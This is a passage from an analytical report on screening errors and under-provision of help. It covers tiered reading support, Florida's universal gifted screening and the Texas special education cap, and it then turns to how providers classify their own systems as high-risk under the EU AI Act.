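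Waiting also does little harm if the next tier is no better than the current one. *Efficacy of a first‐grade responsiveness‐to‐intervention prevention model for struggling readers* (Gilbert, Compton and colleagues, 2013) reports two randomised comparisons, one for each move to a higher tier. The researchers screened and monitored 649 struggling first-graders and found 212 who were not responding to ordinary teaching. They assigned 134 of these to small-group tutoring in tier 2 and left 78 in tier 1. The tutored children made larger gains in word reading, with an effect size of 0.19.

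The second comparison involved 45 children who had not responded to tier 2. Of these, 24 moved to one-to-one lessons in tier 3 and the other 21 continued with the tier 2 small-group lessons. After seven weeks, the researchers detected no difference between the two groups. The tier 3 lessons were more frequent but used the same programme as tier 2, so more of the same teaching may not have been what these children needed.

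The comparison is so small that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from tier 3. With 45 children and no adjustment for their earlier scores, a trial would reliably detect only an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is over twice the largest effect reported by Al Otaiba and colleagues. The later results are more discouraging. By third grade, only 40% of all the children who had received tier 2 tutoring were reading in the normal range, and only 53% of those who had responded well to it were.

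The trial of immediate placement doesn't show that tier 3 is better than tier 2 either. Its tier 3 children did better than similar children who first had eight weeks without extra lessons and then had to pass through tier 2. No comparable children had tier 2 lessons from the start, so starting tier 2 immediately might have produced part of the same gain.

### How the national evaluation worked

Balu and colleagues studied schools that had set up tiers without researchers' help. Their sample had 146 elementary schools in 13 states, all with at least three years of experience using tiers. They collected results for the 2011–12 school year. In first grade, these schools placed 59% of pupils in tier 1, 25% in tier 2 and 16% in tier 3.

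The researchers used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares children just above and just below a school's own cut-off instead of assigning children at random. If a school gives extra help to every child who scores below 40 on the fall test, a child who scores 39 and a child who scores 41 read about equally well, and a lucky or unlucky guess could have put either one on the other side. Without extra help, spring scores should rise smoothly with fall scores, so children on either side of 40 should do about the same. If the extra help works, children just below 40 should do better than that pattern predicts. The estimated effect is the size of the jump in spring scores at the cut-off.

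Some schools made exceptions to their rule, so the researchers calculated two effects. One is the effect of scoring below the cut-off, wherever the school placed the child. The other adjusts for the exceptions to estimate the effect of being placed in tier 2 or 3. Both apply only to children who scored near the cut-off.

| Grade and spring test | Pupils | Effect of scoring below the cut-off | Effect of placement in tier 2 or 3 | 95% range for placement |
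|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1, general reading | 6,224 | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.06 |
| Grade 1, speed of word reading | 5,448 | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Grade 2, speed of word reading | 4,305 | +0.04 | +0.10 | −0.02 to +0.22 |
| Grade 3, state reading test | 6,478 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.10 to +0.08 |

The effects are in standard deviations. First-graders typically gain about 1.5 standard deviations in reading over the year, so a loss of 0.17 is about a tenth of a year's learning. The effects of placement in Grades 2 and 3 were not statistically significant. The second-grade estimate is positive and its range includes a modest benefit, while the third-grade range includes at most a small one.

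Estimates for individual schools varied widely around the averages, from −1.18 to +0.53 in first-grade general reading. Of the 119 schools, 81 had negative estimates (15 statistically significant) and 38 had positive ones (four statistically significant). Placement in a higher tier may have helped borderline readers in a few schools and hindered them in others.

### Why extra help might not have helped

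In many of these schools, the higher tier differed little from the lower one. Balu and colleagues found that 45% of the schools gave extra reading sessions to at least some first-grade groups at every reading level, so some children above the cut-off also received them. In those schools, weaker readers did not get significantly more time in these sessions than other groups, but they did get more small-group teaching during the main reading lesson, about 140 minutes a week compared with 100.

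About two-thirds of the schools held at least some of the extra sessions during the main reading lesson, so a child in one might miss what the rest of the class was learning. The psychologist Jack Fletcher (2015), in *Evaluation of RTI Practices for Elementary School Reading*, argued that many schools had broken the most important rule of tiered support, which is to add to classroom teaching, not replace it. Fletcher also noted that many schools relied on classroom teachers to give the sessions, whereas successful trials had mostly used specially trained staff.

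If both groups got similar help, the measured effect should be close to zero. This fits the results for Grades 2 and 3, but it can't by itself explain why the first-graders who were placed in a higher tier did worse. Replacing good classroom teaching with weaker sessions could explain it. But the evaluators did not find significantly better results in first-grade general reading at schools that held more sessions outside the main lesson. Their estimates for single schools were imprecise, so they may have missed a real link.

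The evaluators suggested three other explanations, all untested. Schools may have flagged the wrong children, the sessions may have suited weaker readers better than borderline ones, or the sessions may have fitted badly with classroom lessons. Fletcher pointed out that roughly 40% of pupils qualified for tier 2 or above, which suggests that either the classroom teaching was weak or the cut-off was in the wrong place. None of these explanations has strong evidence, and Fletcher conceded that the negative result had no obvious explanation.

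### What the critics dispute

The main objection to the evaluation is that it did not test tiered support as designed. *Critique of the National Evaluation of Response to Intervention* (2017) argues that many of the schools were not following the model that research supports, and that children below the cut-off were designated for more intensive help but did not necessarily receive it. The second point has some merit. The evaluators' adjusted estimate accounts for children whom a school placed in a different tier from the one its rule indicated, but it doesn't measure how many lessons each child attended or how good the lessons were.

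The comparison gives a fair estimate of what happened when these schools moved a borderline child into a higher tier. Because so many comparison children also received help, it doesn't give the effect of extra lessons compared with none. Fletcher made the stronger claim that this help violated the assumptions of the evaluation's design, but it is more accurate to say that it changes what the result means.

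Schools also described their own practices in surveys, and the research team did not observe lessons. In the main sample, 86% said they had tiered support fully in place. Fletcher interpreted the results as suggesting that such reports are unreliable. This is a concern beyond this study because a school that believes its upper tier is working has little reason to check.

Some critics think the model is too hard to run. Education Week (2016) quotes Fuchs, a Vanderbilt University researcher, calling it "a machine with many moving parts". According to Vanderbilt University's *A simpler structure, better implementation may be part of the solution* (2017), Fuchs thought it unfair to call the model ineffective when schools could not run it properly, and suggested that more of them might manage with only two tiers. This is a defence of the idea of tiered support, but it is little comfort to a parent,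 because the schools in the evaluation were experienced and had chosen the model, and a random sample of schools in the same states reported following several of its practices less often.

Well-run extra lessons help. Balu and colleagues reviewed 27 studies published since 1999 and found none with a statistically significant negative effect, although most were small and researchers closely controlled the teaching. *Interventions for children and adolescents with specific learning disability and co-occurring disorders* describes a summary of 14 later reviews, which found consistent evidence that explicit, systematic tier 2 teaching improves word reading and, to a lesser extent, comprehension.

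*Hoot Reading & Kansas City Public Schools* (Hsieh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of online tutoring by teachers. It included 1,550 pupils in Grades 1 to 4 at 14 ordinary Kansas City schools that used tiered support. The tutoring had a statistically significant positive effect. According to K-12 Dive's report on the trial, *Virtual tutoring studies offer hope for early literacy outcomes*, pupils who began the year well below grade level benefited in particular.

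A larger trial of whole schools is unfinished. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Impact Evaluation of Training in Multi-Tiered Systems of Support for Reading* (2018) randomly assigned about 140 schools to one of two training programmes in tiered reading support or to their usual practice. Teachers in Grades 1 and 2 received the training from 2021 to 2024. The institute paused the work in February 2025 and resumed it that August, but has not yet listed any results. Because the study provides the training, it should help to show whether outside support fixes the problems found in the earlier evaluation.

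### Why the two studies disagree

The trial and the national evaluation measured different things, so both results can be right. Al Otaiba and colleagues compared all the pupils in the trial, and those who benefited included the weakest readers in each class. Balu and colleagues measured the effect only at the cut-off. About 41% of first-graders were in tiers 2 and 3, so a child at the cut-off was typically not far below the average reader.

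The lessons also differed. In the trial, tutors followed a planned programme, which children received in addition to their full classroom teaching. The waiting group had no extra lessons from the project for the first eight weeks, so the two groups clearly differed in the teaching they received. In the national sample, the extra sessions often took place during classroom reading time, and children on both sides of the cut-off might attend them.

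Neither study shows which difference matters more. The trial did not estimate the effect for children right at its cut-off, and the evaluation could not estimate it for children far below the cut-off. Balu and colleagues warn against concluding that intensive help is wrong for the weakest readers. The trial likewise does not prove that every borderline child should move to more intensive teaching. Its results by tier, and those from Kansas City, suggest that distance from the cut-off matters even when the teaching is good.

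### What a corrected tier is worth

If the higher tier works, correcting a mistake early helps children, especially those furthest below the cut-off. In the trial, a child who needed tier 3 gained about two months of reading progress from starting there at once. A school that finds such a child in December can still provide most of the year's lessons, but very few if it waits until spring to screen again.

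If the higher tier does not work, moving a child up changes the label and uses a teacher's time without improving the child's reading. In the first grades of the national evaluation, the average borderline child would have been better off staying in tier 1. This weakens Reading Rockets' argument for lenient cut-offs, which assumes that extra lessons don't harm capable readers. If a school's upper-tier lessons are weak, raising its cut-off could catch more struggling readers but lower their average results.

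A screen's sensitivity can't show any of this, because it counts every miss equally. If the screen misses a child one point above the cut-off and a child with severe difficulties, each counts as one under-tiered pupil, though the second probably loses much more. Missed children also tend to be close to the cut-off, so the number of misses is a poor measure of harm without a record of each child's distance from the cut-off.

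Schools already have the fall and spring scores needed to check whether their higher tier works for borderline pupils. A single school has too few such pupils for a reliable answer, since even the national estimate, based on more than 6,000 first-graders, had a wide range. A state or very large district could pool its schools' records and repeat the comparison every year. For the weakest readers, who score far from any cut-off, the state or district would need a different test, such as a trial that varies the kind of intensive teaching they receive without withholding help from anyone.

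## Children kept out of the right programme: teacher referral in Florida and an enrolment cap in Texas

In the reading studies, schools tested every pupil. For many other programmes, schools test a child only if a parent or teacher asks, and a school may have reasons not to ask. In Florida, a large school district began testing every second-grader for its gifted classes and found that referral had missed most of the eligible children from disadvantaged families. In Texas, the state pressed school districts to keep special education to 8.5% of enrolment, and pupils with disabilities in the districts under most pressure became less likely to finish high school.

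### How Florida pupils reached the IQ test

Gifted classes are a higher tier for pupils with high measured ability, so a school that leaves an eligible child in an ordinary class has under-tiered that child. Florida requires an IQ of at least 130 for gifted classes, but only 116 for pupils who are still learning English or who get free or cheaper school lunches because of low family income. *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students* (Card and Giuliano, 2016) studied one Florida district. Despite the lower threshold, only 28% of the district's gifted third-graders were Black or Hispanic, compared with 60% of all its pupils. Thirteen of its ordinary elementary schools had no gifted third-graders.

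Before 2005, district psychologists tested the children whom parents and teachers referred. Parents who could pay for a private test could skip the queue. In spring 2005, the district also began giving every second-grader a non-verbal reasoning test in class, which took less than an hour. Children who scored at least 130, or 115 if they were disadvantaged, could be referred to a psychologist for the full IQ test. Parents and teachers could still refer children, and the IQ requirements stayed the same.

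### What testing everyone changed

Card and Giuliano compared third-graders at 140 schools in 2004 and 2005, who had not taken the new test, with those in 2006 and 2007. In the table, "disadvantaged" pupils are those who could qualify under the lower IQ threshold. The last column adjusts for gradual changes that were already under way.

| Third-graders | Gifted, 2004–2005 | Gifted, 2006–2007 | Change due to screening (percentage points) |
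|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3% | 5.5% | +1.5 |
| Disadvantaged | 1.4% | 4.3% | +2.5 |
| Not disadvantaged | 5.1% | 6.6% | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Black | 1.1% | 2.7% | +0.9 |
| Hispanic | 2.1% | 5.7% | +2.7 |
| White | 5.8% | 7.6% | +0.7 (not significant) |

After the change, each of the 140 schools had at least one gifted third-grader. The gifted share at similar schools elsewhere in Florida changed only from 3.5% to 3.7% over the same years, so a statewide trend can't explain the rise.

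The district then ran short of money in the recession. It cut funding for IQ tests in 2007 and suspended the screening in 2010. By 2011, the gifted share had fallen back to its 2004–2005 level. If the programme had worked by teaching adults to recognise gifted children, some of the gain should have lasted.

### Referral as a hidden gate

Among disadvantaged pupils, those found only by the screening had an average IQ of about 124, the same as those adults would have referred anyway. A fifth of the pupils found only by the screening scored 130 or more, so they would have met the ordinary standard too. But this group's marks on state reading and maths tests were about a third of a standard deviation lower than those of the pupils adults would have referred. Card and Giuliano suggest that parents and teachers overlook able children whose schoolwork is unremarkable, especially when the family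 doesn't speak English at home.

Pupils therefore had to be referred before they could take the IQ test, which the district's rules described as the standard. Referral alone identified 1.4% of disadvantaged pupils, and referral plus universal testing identified 4.3%. If the IQ test never made a mistake, the old system found at most a third of the disadvantaged pupils who qualified, or about two-fifths after allowing for the trend. On that assumption, an evaluator who checked the test only on children who took it would have reported 100% sensitivity. A company that classifies its own AI systems similarly controls which ones receive further scrutiny, and requiring it to register every system would be the counterpart of Florida's universal testing.

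With screening in place, the district still considered a checklist and the views of parents and teachers after the IQ test. In 2006–2007, 6.4% of disadvantaged pupils had a high enough IQ, but only 4.3% entered the programme, a loss of about a third. Among other pupils, the loss was about a seventh. The figures don't show whether staff turned these children down, their parents declined the place, or the paperwork was unfinished.

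McBee (2016), in *What You Don't Look For, You Won't Find*, a commentary on an earlier version of the study, also sought an explanation in the nomination stage. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere, because Card and Giuliano studied a single district that had few gifted pupils to begin with. They also acknowledge that the non-verbal test and the lower threshold for disadvantaged pupils may both have contributed to the result.

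New York City moved in the other direction in 2021, when it replaced an entrance exam for gifted kindergarten classes with teachers' recommendations and interviews. Chin and Kocks (2025), in *Sorting or Supporting?*, report that the low-income share of these classes rose from 22% to 28%, and estimate from a model that average ability fell. This is compatible with the Florida result because New York's old system also limited who was tested. Families had to request the exam, and teachers may have reached some who would never have done so.

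### What the missed pupils lost

Finding more gifted children does little good if gifted classes don't help them. In *Does Gifted Education Work?*, Card and Giuliano (2014) compared pupils just above and just below the IQ cut-offs and found no effect of gifted classes on reading or maths at the end of fourth grade. Chin and Kocks found no effect on test scores in New York either.

Later results from Florida are more encouraging. Card, Giuliano and the economist Eric Chyn followed about 3,500 disadvantaged pupils with IQs near 116 (*How a Gifted Program Impacts Disadvantaged Students*, Education Next, 2026). Among boys in the programme, 74% entered college within a year of high school, compared with 46% of similar boys who narrowly missed the cut-off. Girls gained little, and test scores again hardly changed. The boys in the programme took harder courses and earned better maths grades, perhaps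 because gifted pupils met regularly with specialists who helped them choose classes.

An evaluator who looked only at test scores would have concluded that missing these boys did no harm. The college estimate covers only pupils who stayed in the district for at least seven years after fifth grade, and it provides little evidence about children with much higher IQs.

### How the Texas target worked

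In Florida, adults overlooked children without any instruction to do so. Texas gave its school districts a reason to keep children out.

Special education gives pupils with disabilities individual help, such as a classroom aide, therapy or extra time in tests. Federal law requires each state to find and evaluate every child who may need it, and sets no limit on how many can qualify. After an unexpected budget cut in 2003, Texas legislators considered capping special education enrolment to control costs. In the 2004–05 school year, the Texas Education Agency, which oversees the state's public schools, added an enrolment target of 8.5% of pupils to its yearly monitoring of districts.

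The agency graded each district from 0, the best, to 3. In 2016, a district scored 0 if it served up to 8.5% of its pupils, 1 up to 11%, 2 up to 15%, and 3 above that. The top grade had no lower limit, so a district that served no pupils would also have scored 0. The agency told federal investigators that only a 3 was enough by itself to bring state intervention, though a 2 could count against a district with other poor results.

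The mild penalties had a large effect. *The Long-Run Impacts of Special Education* (Ballis and Heath, 2021) reports that only 9% of districts met the 8.5% target at first. Special education rates had been steady for five years, then dropped sharply, and the districts furthest above the target cut the most. That pattern is better evidence that the target caused the drop than the statewide decline alone would be.

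According to the U.S. Department of Education (2018), the number of Texas pupils in special education fell from 509,401 in 2003–04 to 477,281 in 2016–17, while total enrolment grew by more than a million. If the share had stayed the same, about 153,000 more children would have been in special education in 2016–17. This is close to the *Houston Chronicle*'s figure of around 150,000 children denied services, as reported by the public radio station WFDD. The 153,000 figure is only an estimate, because nobody knows how many of those children a proper evaluation would have found eligible.

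### What federal investigators found

The *Chronicle* exposed the target in 2016. Federal officials had looked at the state's monitoring system during visits in 2006 and 2011, but they didn't examine whether the target was reducing enrolment until after the newspaper's investigation. They held public meetings across the state and visited 12 districts in February 2017.

The U.S. Department of Education's *Texas Part B 2017 Monitoring Visit Letter* describes how districts cut their special education rates. In one district, the central office reviewed every request to refer a child for evaluation, and a later plan listed fewer referrals as a measure of success. The district's special education rate fell from 12.5% in 2005 to 9.8% in 2012. In another district, the superintendent told investigators that he "leans on the administrators" when numbers are too high, because the school board leans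 on him. The rate there fell from 12.5% to 7.8% by 2016. Investigators found no evidence that these districts had previously been serving children who didn't qualify.

Schools also used the lower tiers of support to delay evaluations. Many teachers believed that a child had to go through every tier before a referral, although the state's written guidance contradicted this. When one family moved to Texas with evaluation records from another state, the school gave the child ten minutes of extra help a day and delayed a new evaluation for three and a half years, after which the child qualified. Other children got classroom adjustments under a disability discrimination law, and the number of pupils receiving them rose from 55,434 in 2004 to 132,078 in 2011–12. These adjustments may have been enough for some, but investigators found that schools used them to avoid evaluating others whom teachers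 suspected of needing more help.

Education Week's *Special Education* (2018) describes a boy with Down syndrome whose school at first refused him services because he could read at grade level. A legally blind girl was refused services because she could read a page if she held it close to her face. In both cases the school already knew about the disability, so a more sensitive test would not have helped.

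Texas dropped the target in 2017, and the legislature banned any similar measure. In January 2018, the department ruled that the state had broken federal law and told it to plan how to find the children schools should have referred. Special education enrolment has risen sharply since the target ended, according to WFDD. The Texas Education Agency's *FFY 2024 State Performance Plan/Annual Performance Report* records that the state received a federal rating of "Meets Requirements" for the 2023 fiscal year.

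### How a limit on places causes under-tiering

If a programme has fewer places than children who need it, some will miss out however good the test is. The highest possible sensitivity is the number of places divided by the number of children in need. If all of the 11.8% of Texas pupils in special education in 2003–04 needed it, places for 8.5% would limit even a perfect screen to a sensitivity of 72%. One district that investigators studied had a rate of 15.3% in 2005. If its need was really that high, the same cap would limit sensitivity to 56%.

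A better test can only improve the choice of which children get the places. It could also hide the shortage, because a district that raises its threshold until only as many children qualify as it has places for will have no waiting list. Black and Baldwin warn of the same problem in environmental agencies, which may call only as many sites "high risk" as they have staff to handle. An agency can avoid this by assessing need first and separately recording how many cases it lacks the capacity to handle.

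### What happened to pupils who lost services

Ballis and Heath followed 227,555 pupils who were in special education in fifth grade before the target took effect. The target put more pressure on some of these pupils than on others. A district with 13% of its pupils in special education had to cut more than one with 9%, and a pupil who reached fifth grade in 2005 spent more school years under the target than one who did so in 2000. To measure each pupil's exposure, Ballis and Heath multiplied the district's distance above 8.5% by the share of the years between fifth and ninth grade in which the target applied. They then compared later pupils with earlier ones from the same district, and checked whether outcomes worsened more in districts where exposure rose more. The table shows the effect on a pupil who was under the target for all the years from fifth to ninth grade in an average district,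 which started 4.5 percentage points above the target.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of the target (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Out of special education by ninth grade | 27.5% | +3.7 |
| Completed high school | 71.8% | −2.0 |
| Entered college | 32.7% | −1.2 |

These averages include many pupils who kept their services. Ballis and Heath estimated the effect on those who lost them by focusing on pupils with milder conditions, mostly learning disabilities, who spent most of the day in ordinary classes. In this group, the target raised removals by 4.3 percentage points and lowered high school completion by 2.2 points. If the whole drop came from the pupils who were removed, losing services cut their chance of finishing school by about 52 points (2.2 ÷ 4.3). The same calculation gives 38 points for college entry.

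Both figures are very uncertain. The 95% range for finishing school is about 16 to 88 points, and for college about 3 to 73. The calculation also assumes the target harmed pupils only by removing them from special education. Ballis and Heath found no change in class size or spending per pupil, which supports the assumption. But college entry also fell slightly among pupils who were not in special education in fifth grade, which suggests the harm may have spread to classmates. If pupils who kept their services were also harmed, the estimates for those who lost them are too high.

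### Which pupils lost most

The target raised the likelihood of losing services by about 5 percentage points for low-income pupils and 3 for other pupils. Ballis and Heath suggest that poorer parents were less able to challenge a school's decision. The fall in college entry was concentrated among low-income pupils and among Black and Hispanic pupils, and the researchers detected no fall among better-off or White pupils.

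The pattern for finishing high school is less clear. The target's estimated effect was almost the same for low-income pupils as for others, although Ballis and Heath describe the losses as concentrated among disadvantaged pupils. The estimate was worse in wealthy districts than in poorer ones, although they argue that wealthy districts protected their pupils better. The estimate for wealthy districts is based on only 8,579 pupils and is too imprecise to settle the question. The evidence is stronger that pupils in districts with low average test scores lost more.

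### Did the lost help cause the harm?

Texas pupils in special education could sometimes graduate without passing the state's exit exam. A pupil who lost services might therefore drop out because graduation had become harder, even if the services had taught them nothing. Losing services made borderline pupils about 70 percentage points more likely to take the exam.

Ballis and Heath reply that completion fell most among pupils who would probably have taken the exam anyway, and they calculate that too few such pupils fail it to account for the whole drop. But some of these pupils might have been allowed to graduate after failing if they had stayed in special education, so Ballis and Heath could not rule out this explanation. They also found no rise in absences or suspensions, and no fall in test scores, that would show how losing help harmed pupils. Chalkbeat's *Hit hardest by Texas' illegal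 special education cap* (2019) accepts that the cap did harm but argues that the results don't isolate the effect of the services. It also cites another study that found little long-term benefit from special education.

The pupils lost something important either way, but the difference matters to a school deciding how to help, because changing a graduation rule costs much less than hiring classroom aides.

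Ballis, Dieckmann and Rosa (2025), in *Sibling Spillovers and Special Education Access*, found that when a child was more likely to lose services, siblings in ordinary classes did better in the long run, probably because parents changed how they divided their time and money. Texas separately limited the over-representation of Black and Hispanic pupils in special education. Ballis and Heath report from a companion study that Black pupils made small gains when they left special education in districts where Black pupils were especially over-represented. Some of those pupils may have been placed in too high a tier, so reducing places can help when the original assignments were wrong.

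### Children who never got in

The main results cover only children who already had services and then lost them. Ballis and Heath could not identify the children schools would have admitted without the target, because a child who was never evaluated looks the same in the records as one who never needed help. They caution that the effects on these children may differ. A child who never enters special education avoids any stigma from the label and doesn't come to rely on support that later disappears, but also misses the early years of help that the pupils in the study received.

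The closest evidence comes from pupils who were in ordinary education in fifth grade. In an average district, the target reduced their chance of being in special education in ninth grade, which was already low, by 0.7 percentage points, and their chance of entering college by 0.9 percentage points. If both estimates are accurate, the pupils missing from special education in ninth grade can't account for the whole drop in college entry, even if all of them would otherwise have gone to college. Some of the drop probably reflects harm to classmates.

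Even this group excludes the youngest children. Most pupils enter special education during elementary school, but a first-grader whom a school refused to evaluate in 2006 was too young to be in the study. To measure what such children lost, researchers would need independent assessments, made at the time, of a sample of pupils outside special education.

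## The EU AI Act: providers classify their own systems

Texas gave school districts a reason to keep children out of special education and let them decide which children to evaluate. The EU's AI Act creates a similar conflict of interest. A *provider*, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, decides whether the system is high-risk. A high-risk system costs the provider much more in testing and paperwork. Authorities can overrule the decision later if they discover a mistake.

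Nobody knows yet how often providers will classify their systems correctly, because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. A study of 628 German start-ups reported that a group of language models identified every high-risk company, but its way of checking the models may have hidden some misses. The study also didn't test the exemption that gives providers the most room to argue.

### When the rules apply

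The high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use that the Act lists as sensitive, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

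Whether a high-risk system has to meet the Act's requirements can depend on when it was launched. A system already on the market when the rules for it take effect is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design, and the exemption covers new copies of the same type and model. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could go on selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

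The European Commission published the most detailed guide to classification, its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), public consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

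### A hiring tool and its intended purpose

Suppose a company sells AI software that reads job applications, scores each applicant's fit for the vacancy, and shows the recruiter the five highest scorers. To find its tier under Article 6 of the Act, the company starts with the tool's *intended purpose*, which is the use the company describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This tool's purpose is plainly to help choose whom to hire.

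The purpose is less obvious for a general assistant that can also rank CVs. Its provider might try to stay in the low tier by forbidding use in hiring in the terms of service. The European Commission would not accept this if the provider's examples or advertising promote such use. If a provider presents its product as suitable for almost anything, the intended purpose includes high-risk uses unless the provider excludes them clearly and consistently. (The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models underneath such products, and uses training compute to screen them.)

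The provider's duties may also pass to a customer, such as an employer that sets up the assistant to rank applicants even though the provider properly excluded hiring. An employer that does not know about Article 6 could then put the system in the wrong tier without ever considering which tier applies.

### Two routes into the high tier

One route to high-risk status is through product safety law. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The European Union narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in 2026. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count. The hiring tool is not part of any such product, so this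 route doesn't apply.

The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas, including education, policing, border control and employment. The employment entry covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates, and the hiring tool does both. The tool doesn't have to make the final choice, because the European Commission counts any system that appreciably influences the decision.

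A provider therefore can't leave the high tier just by promising that a person will decide. The draft describes a tool that searches applicants' records and rates each person as low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the results, but an employer with many applicants may exclude those rated high-risk before anyone opens their files. The tool is still in the high tier. Human oversight is one of that tier's duties, and adding it does not excuse a provider from the others.

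Some recruitment software is not on the list. A program that displays an applicant's employment history without judging it may fall outside. A system that places a job advertisement on a website because of the site's subject, and shows it to every visitor, is also outside. A system that analyses people's online behaviour to choose who sees the advertisement is on the list, because the people it leaves out may never learn of the job.

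The list is exhaustive, so if a new and dangerous use is not on it, the provider can classify the system correctly and still have no high-risk duties. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses under certain conditions. Until it adds this one, reading the rules more carefully won't make the system high-risk.

### Four conditions for release

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk tier if the system meets any one of four conditions. The table applies these conditions to different kinds of hiring software. Most examples come from the Commission's draft, and the others adapt the draft's examples from other fields.

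| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already chosen | Chooses the required qualifications itself |
| Improves the result of finished human work | Corrects the wording of a recruiter's finished assessment | Proposes a substantially different ranking |
| Detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Flags finished hiring decisions that differ from the usual pattern, for a person to review | Proposes a new decision based on the pattern |
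| Performs a preparatory task | Converts CVs to one file format or sorts degrees into standard categories | Scores how well each applicant fits the job |

The hiring tool meets none of the four conditions. Scoring people involves judging them, so it is more than a procedural task. The recruiter has not yet assessed the applicants, so the tool has no finished work to improve or compare with earlier decisions. Finally, a preparatory tool may supply only general input, and a score is a specific evaluation of the applicant.

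None of the conditions depends on how much harm the system might do. The European Commission confirms that the test includes no separate risk assessment and that a system may qualify even though some risks remain. This makes the test easy to apply, but it can miss harm that the conditions don't describe. Suppose a program that converts CVs to a standard format loses the work history from any CV with an unusual layout. Its task is procedural, but its errors could keep applicants from getting interviews. An authority could object that the program influenced the outcome, because under the draft the conditions must be read narrowly and a system exempted from the high-risk tier must not materially affect the decision. By then the provider would already have exempted the program, perhaps without knowing about the fault.

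Few hiring tools will qualify for the exemption if authorities follow the draft. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary for employers, concludes that it offers employers limited relief.

### The profiling exception

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. *Profiling* means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The hiring tool does this when it scores applicants. Even if its provider had wrongly concluded that the scores were only preparatory, the profiling rule would have kept the tool in the high tier.

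Like a second reading test given alongside the first, the exception can catch a system that a provider wrongly exempted under one of the four conditions. It won't help if the provider doesn't realise that its software scores people.

Profiling can also involve people other than the applicants. The draft gives the example of a system that looks for departures from an employer's past hiring decisions. This system could meet the third condition, but it is still high-risk because it profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics.

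The European Commission would assess several programs together if their joint output influences the decision. A provider therefore could not avoid the rules by splitting the tool into one program that reads CVs, another that matches them to the vacancy and a third that orders the results. The same applies to AI agents that work together. A component can fall outside the rules only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the assessment of individual cases.

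### What a provider must document and register

A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning before putting the system on the market. The document must describe the system's purpose and explain why its use is on the high-risk list, which condition exempts it, and why it does not profile people. An authority can ask for the document at any time. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, where customers can check that it claimed the exemption.

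In 2026, the European Union kept this registration duty but removed from the form the provider's short summary of its reasons for treating the system as not high-risk and the list of countries where the system was available. The database will still show which of the four conditions the provider relied on. Journalists and rejected applicants will no longer be able to read the reasoning there, even though lawmakers described registration as crucial for public accountability.

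These duties apply only to providers that accept their system has a listed use. A provider that decides its software isn't for recruitment has no exemption to document or register, so a mistake in that decision may be more likely to go unnoticed than a wrongly claimed exemption. Claiming the exemption would also put the product's name in a database that authorities can search, which gives a company that wants to avoid attention a reason to argue that its product is outside the list.

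The EU database will cover only the cases that someone put forward, as Florida's IQ test records did before universal screening. It should help an authority find bad reasons for claiming the exemption, but it won't include providers that never considered the list of high-risk uses.

### What authorities can do about a wrong claim

Each country has market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules. They can evaluate a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk, order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements, and demand other corrections. According to the European Commission, they can also impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to get around the rules. That purpose may be hard to prove, because a provider with a written assessment can say it made an honest mistake.

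Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum fine for breaking the main high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to small mid-caps, the EU's term for somewhat larger companies. Giving an authority false or misleading information carries a separate maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

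The lower limit may not deter a small company. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* cites an estimate that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to comply for one high-risk product. If the company has a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine under the 3% limit is €60,000. The low end of that estimate exceeds the maximum fine for any company with a turnover below €7.2 million. If authorities catch a company, it may also have to pay for compliance or withdraw its product, but a company that thinks detection is unlikely could save money by taking the risk.

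Some providers will deal with the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, instead of a national authority. The office supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the general-purpose model they are built on. If a large model developer sells a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office supervises it, but a national authority supervises a similar tool that a start-up builds on the same model. The two supervisors might disagree about which tier these nearly identical products belong in.

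The European Union's AI Office can investigate companies by inspecting their premises, copying records, questioning staff and demanding access to their systems. It can fine companies for breaching any part of the Act that applies to them, and can add daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until they cooperate. If a national authority asks it to look into a system, the office must say within four months whether it will act. It must publish its decisions on non-compliance, which could show other providers where they have misread the rules.

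These powers work best once someone suspects that a system is misclassified. An authority may learn of a mistake from a complaint, an accident or a suspicious entry in the database. But an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected may not know that the employer used one, let alone how the provider classified it. Authorities can check systems that nobody has complained about, but the Act does not require them to audit a random sample of systems in the low tier.

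### How accurately people apply the rules

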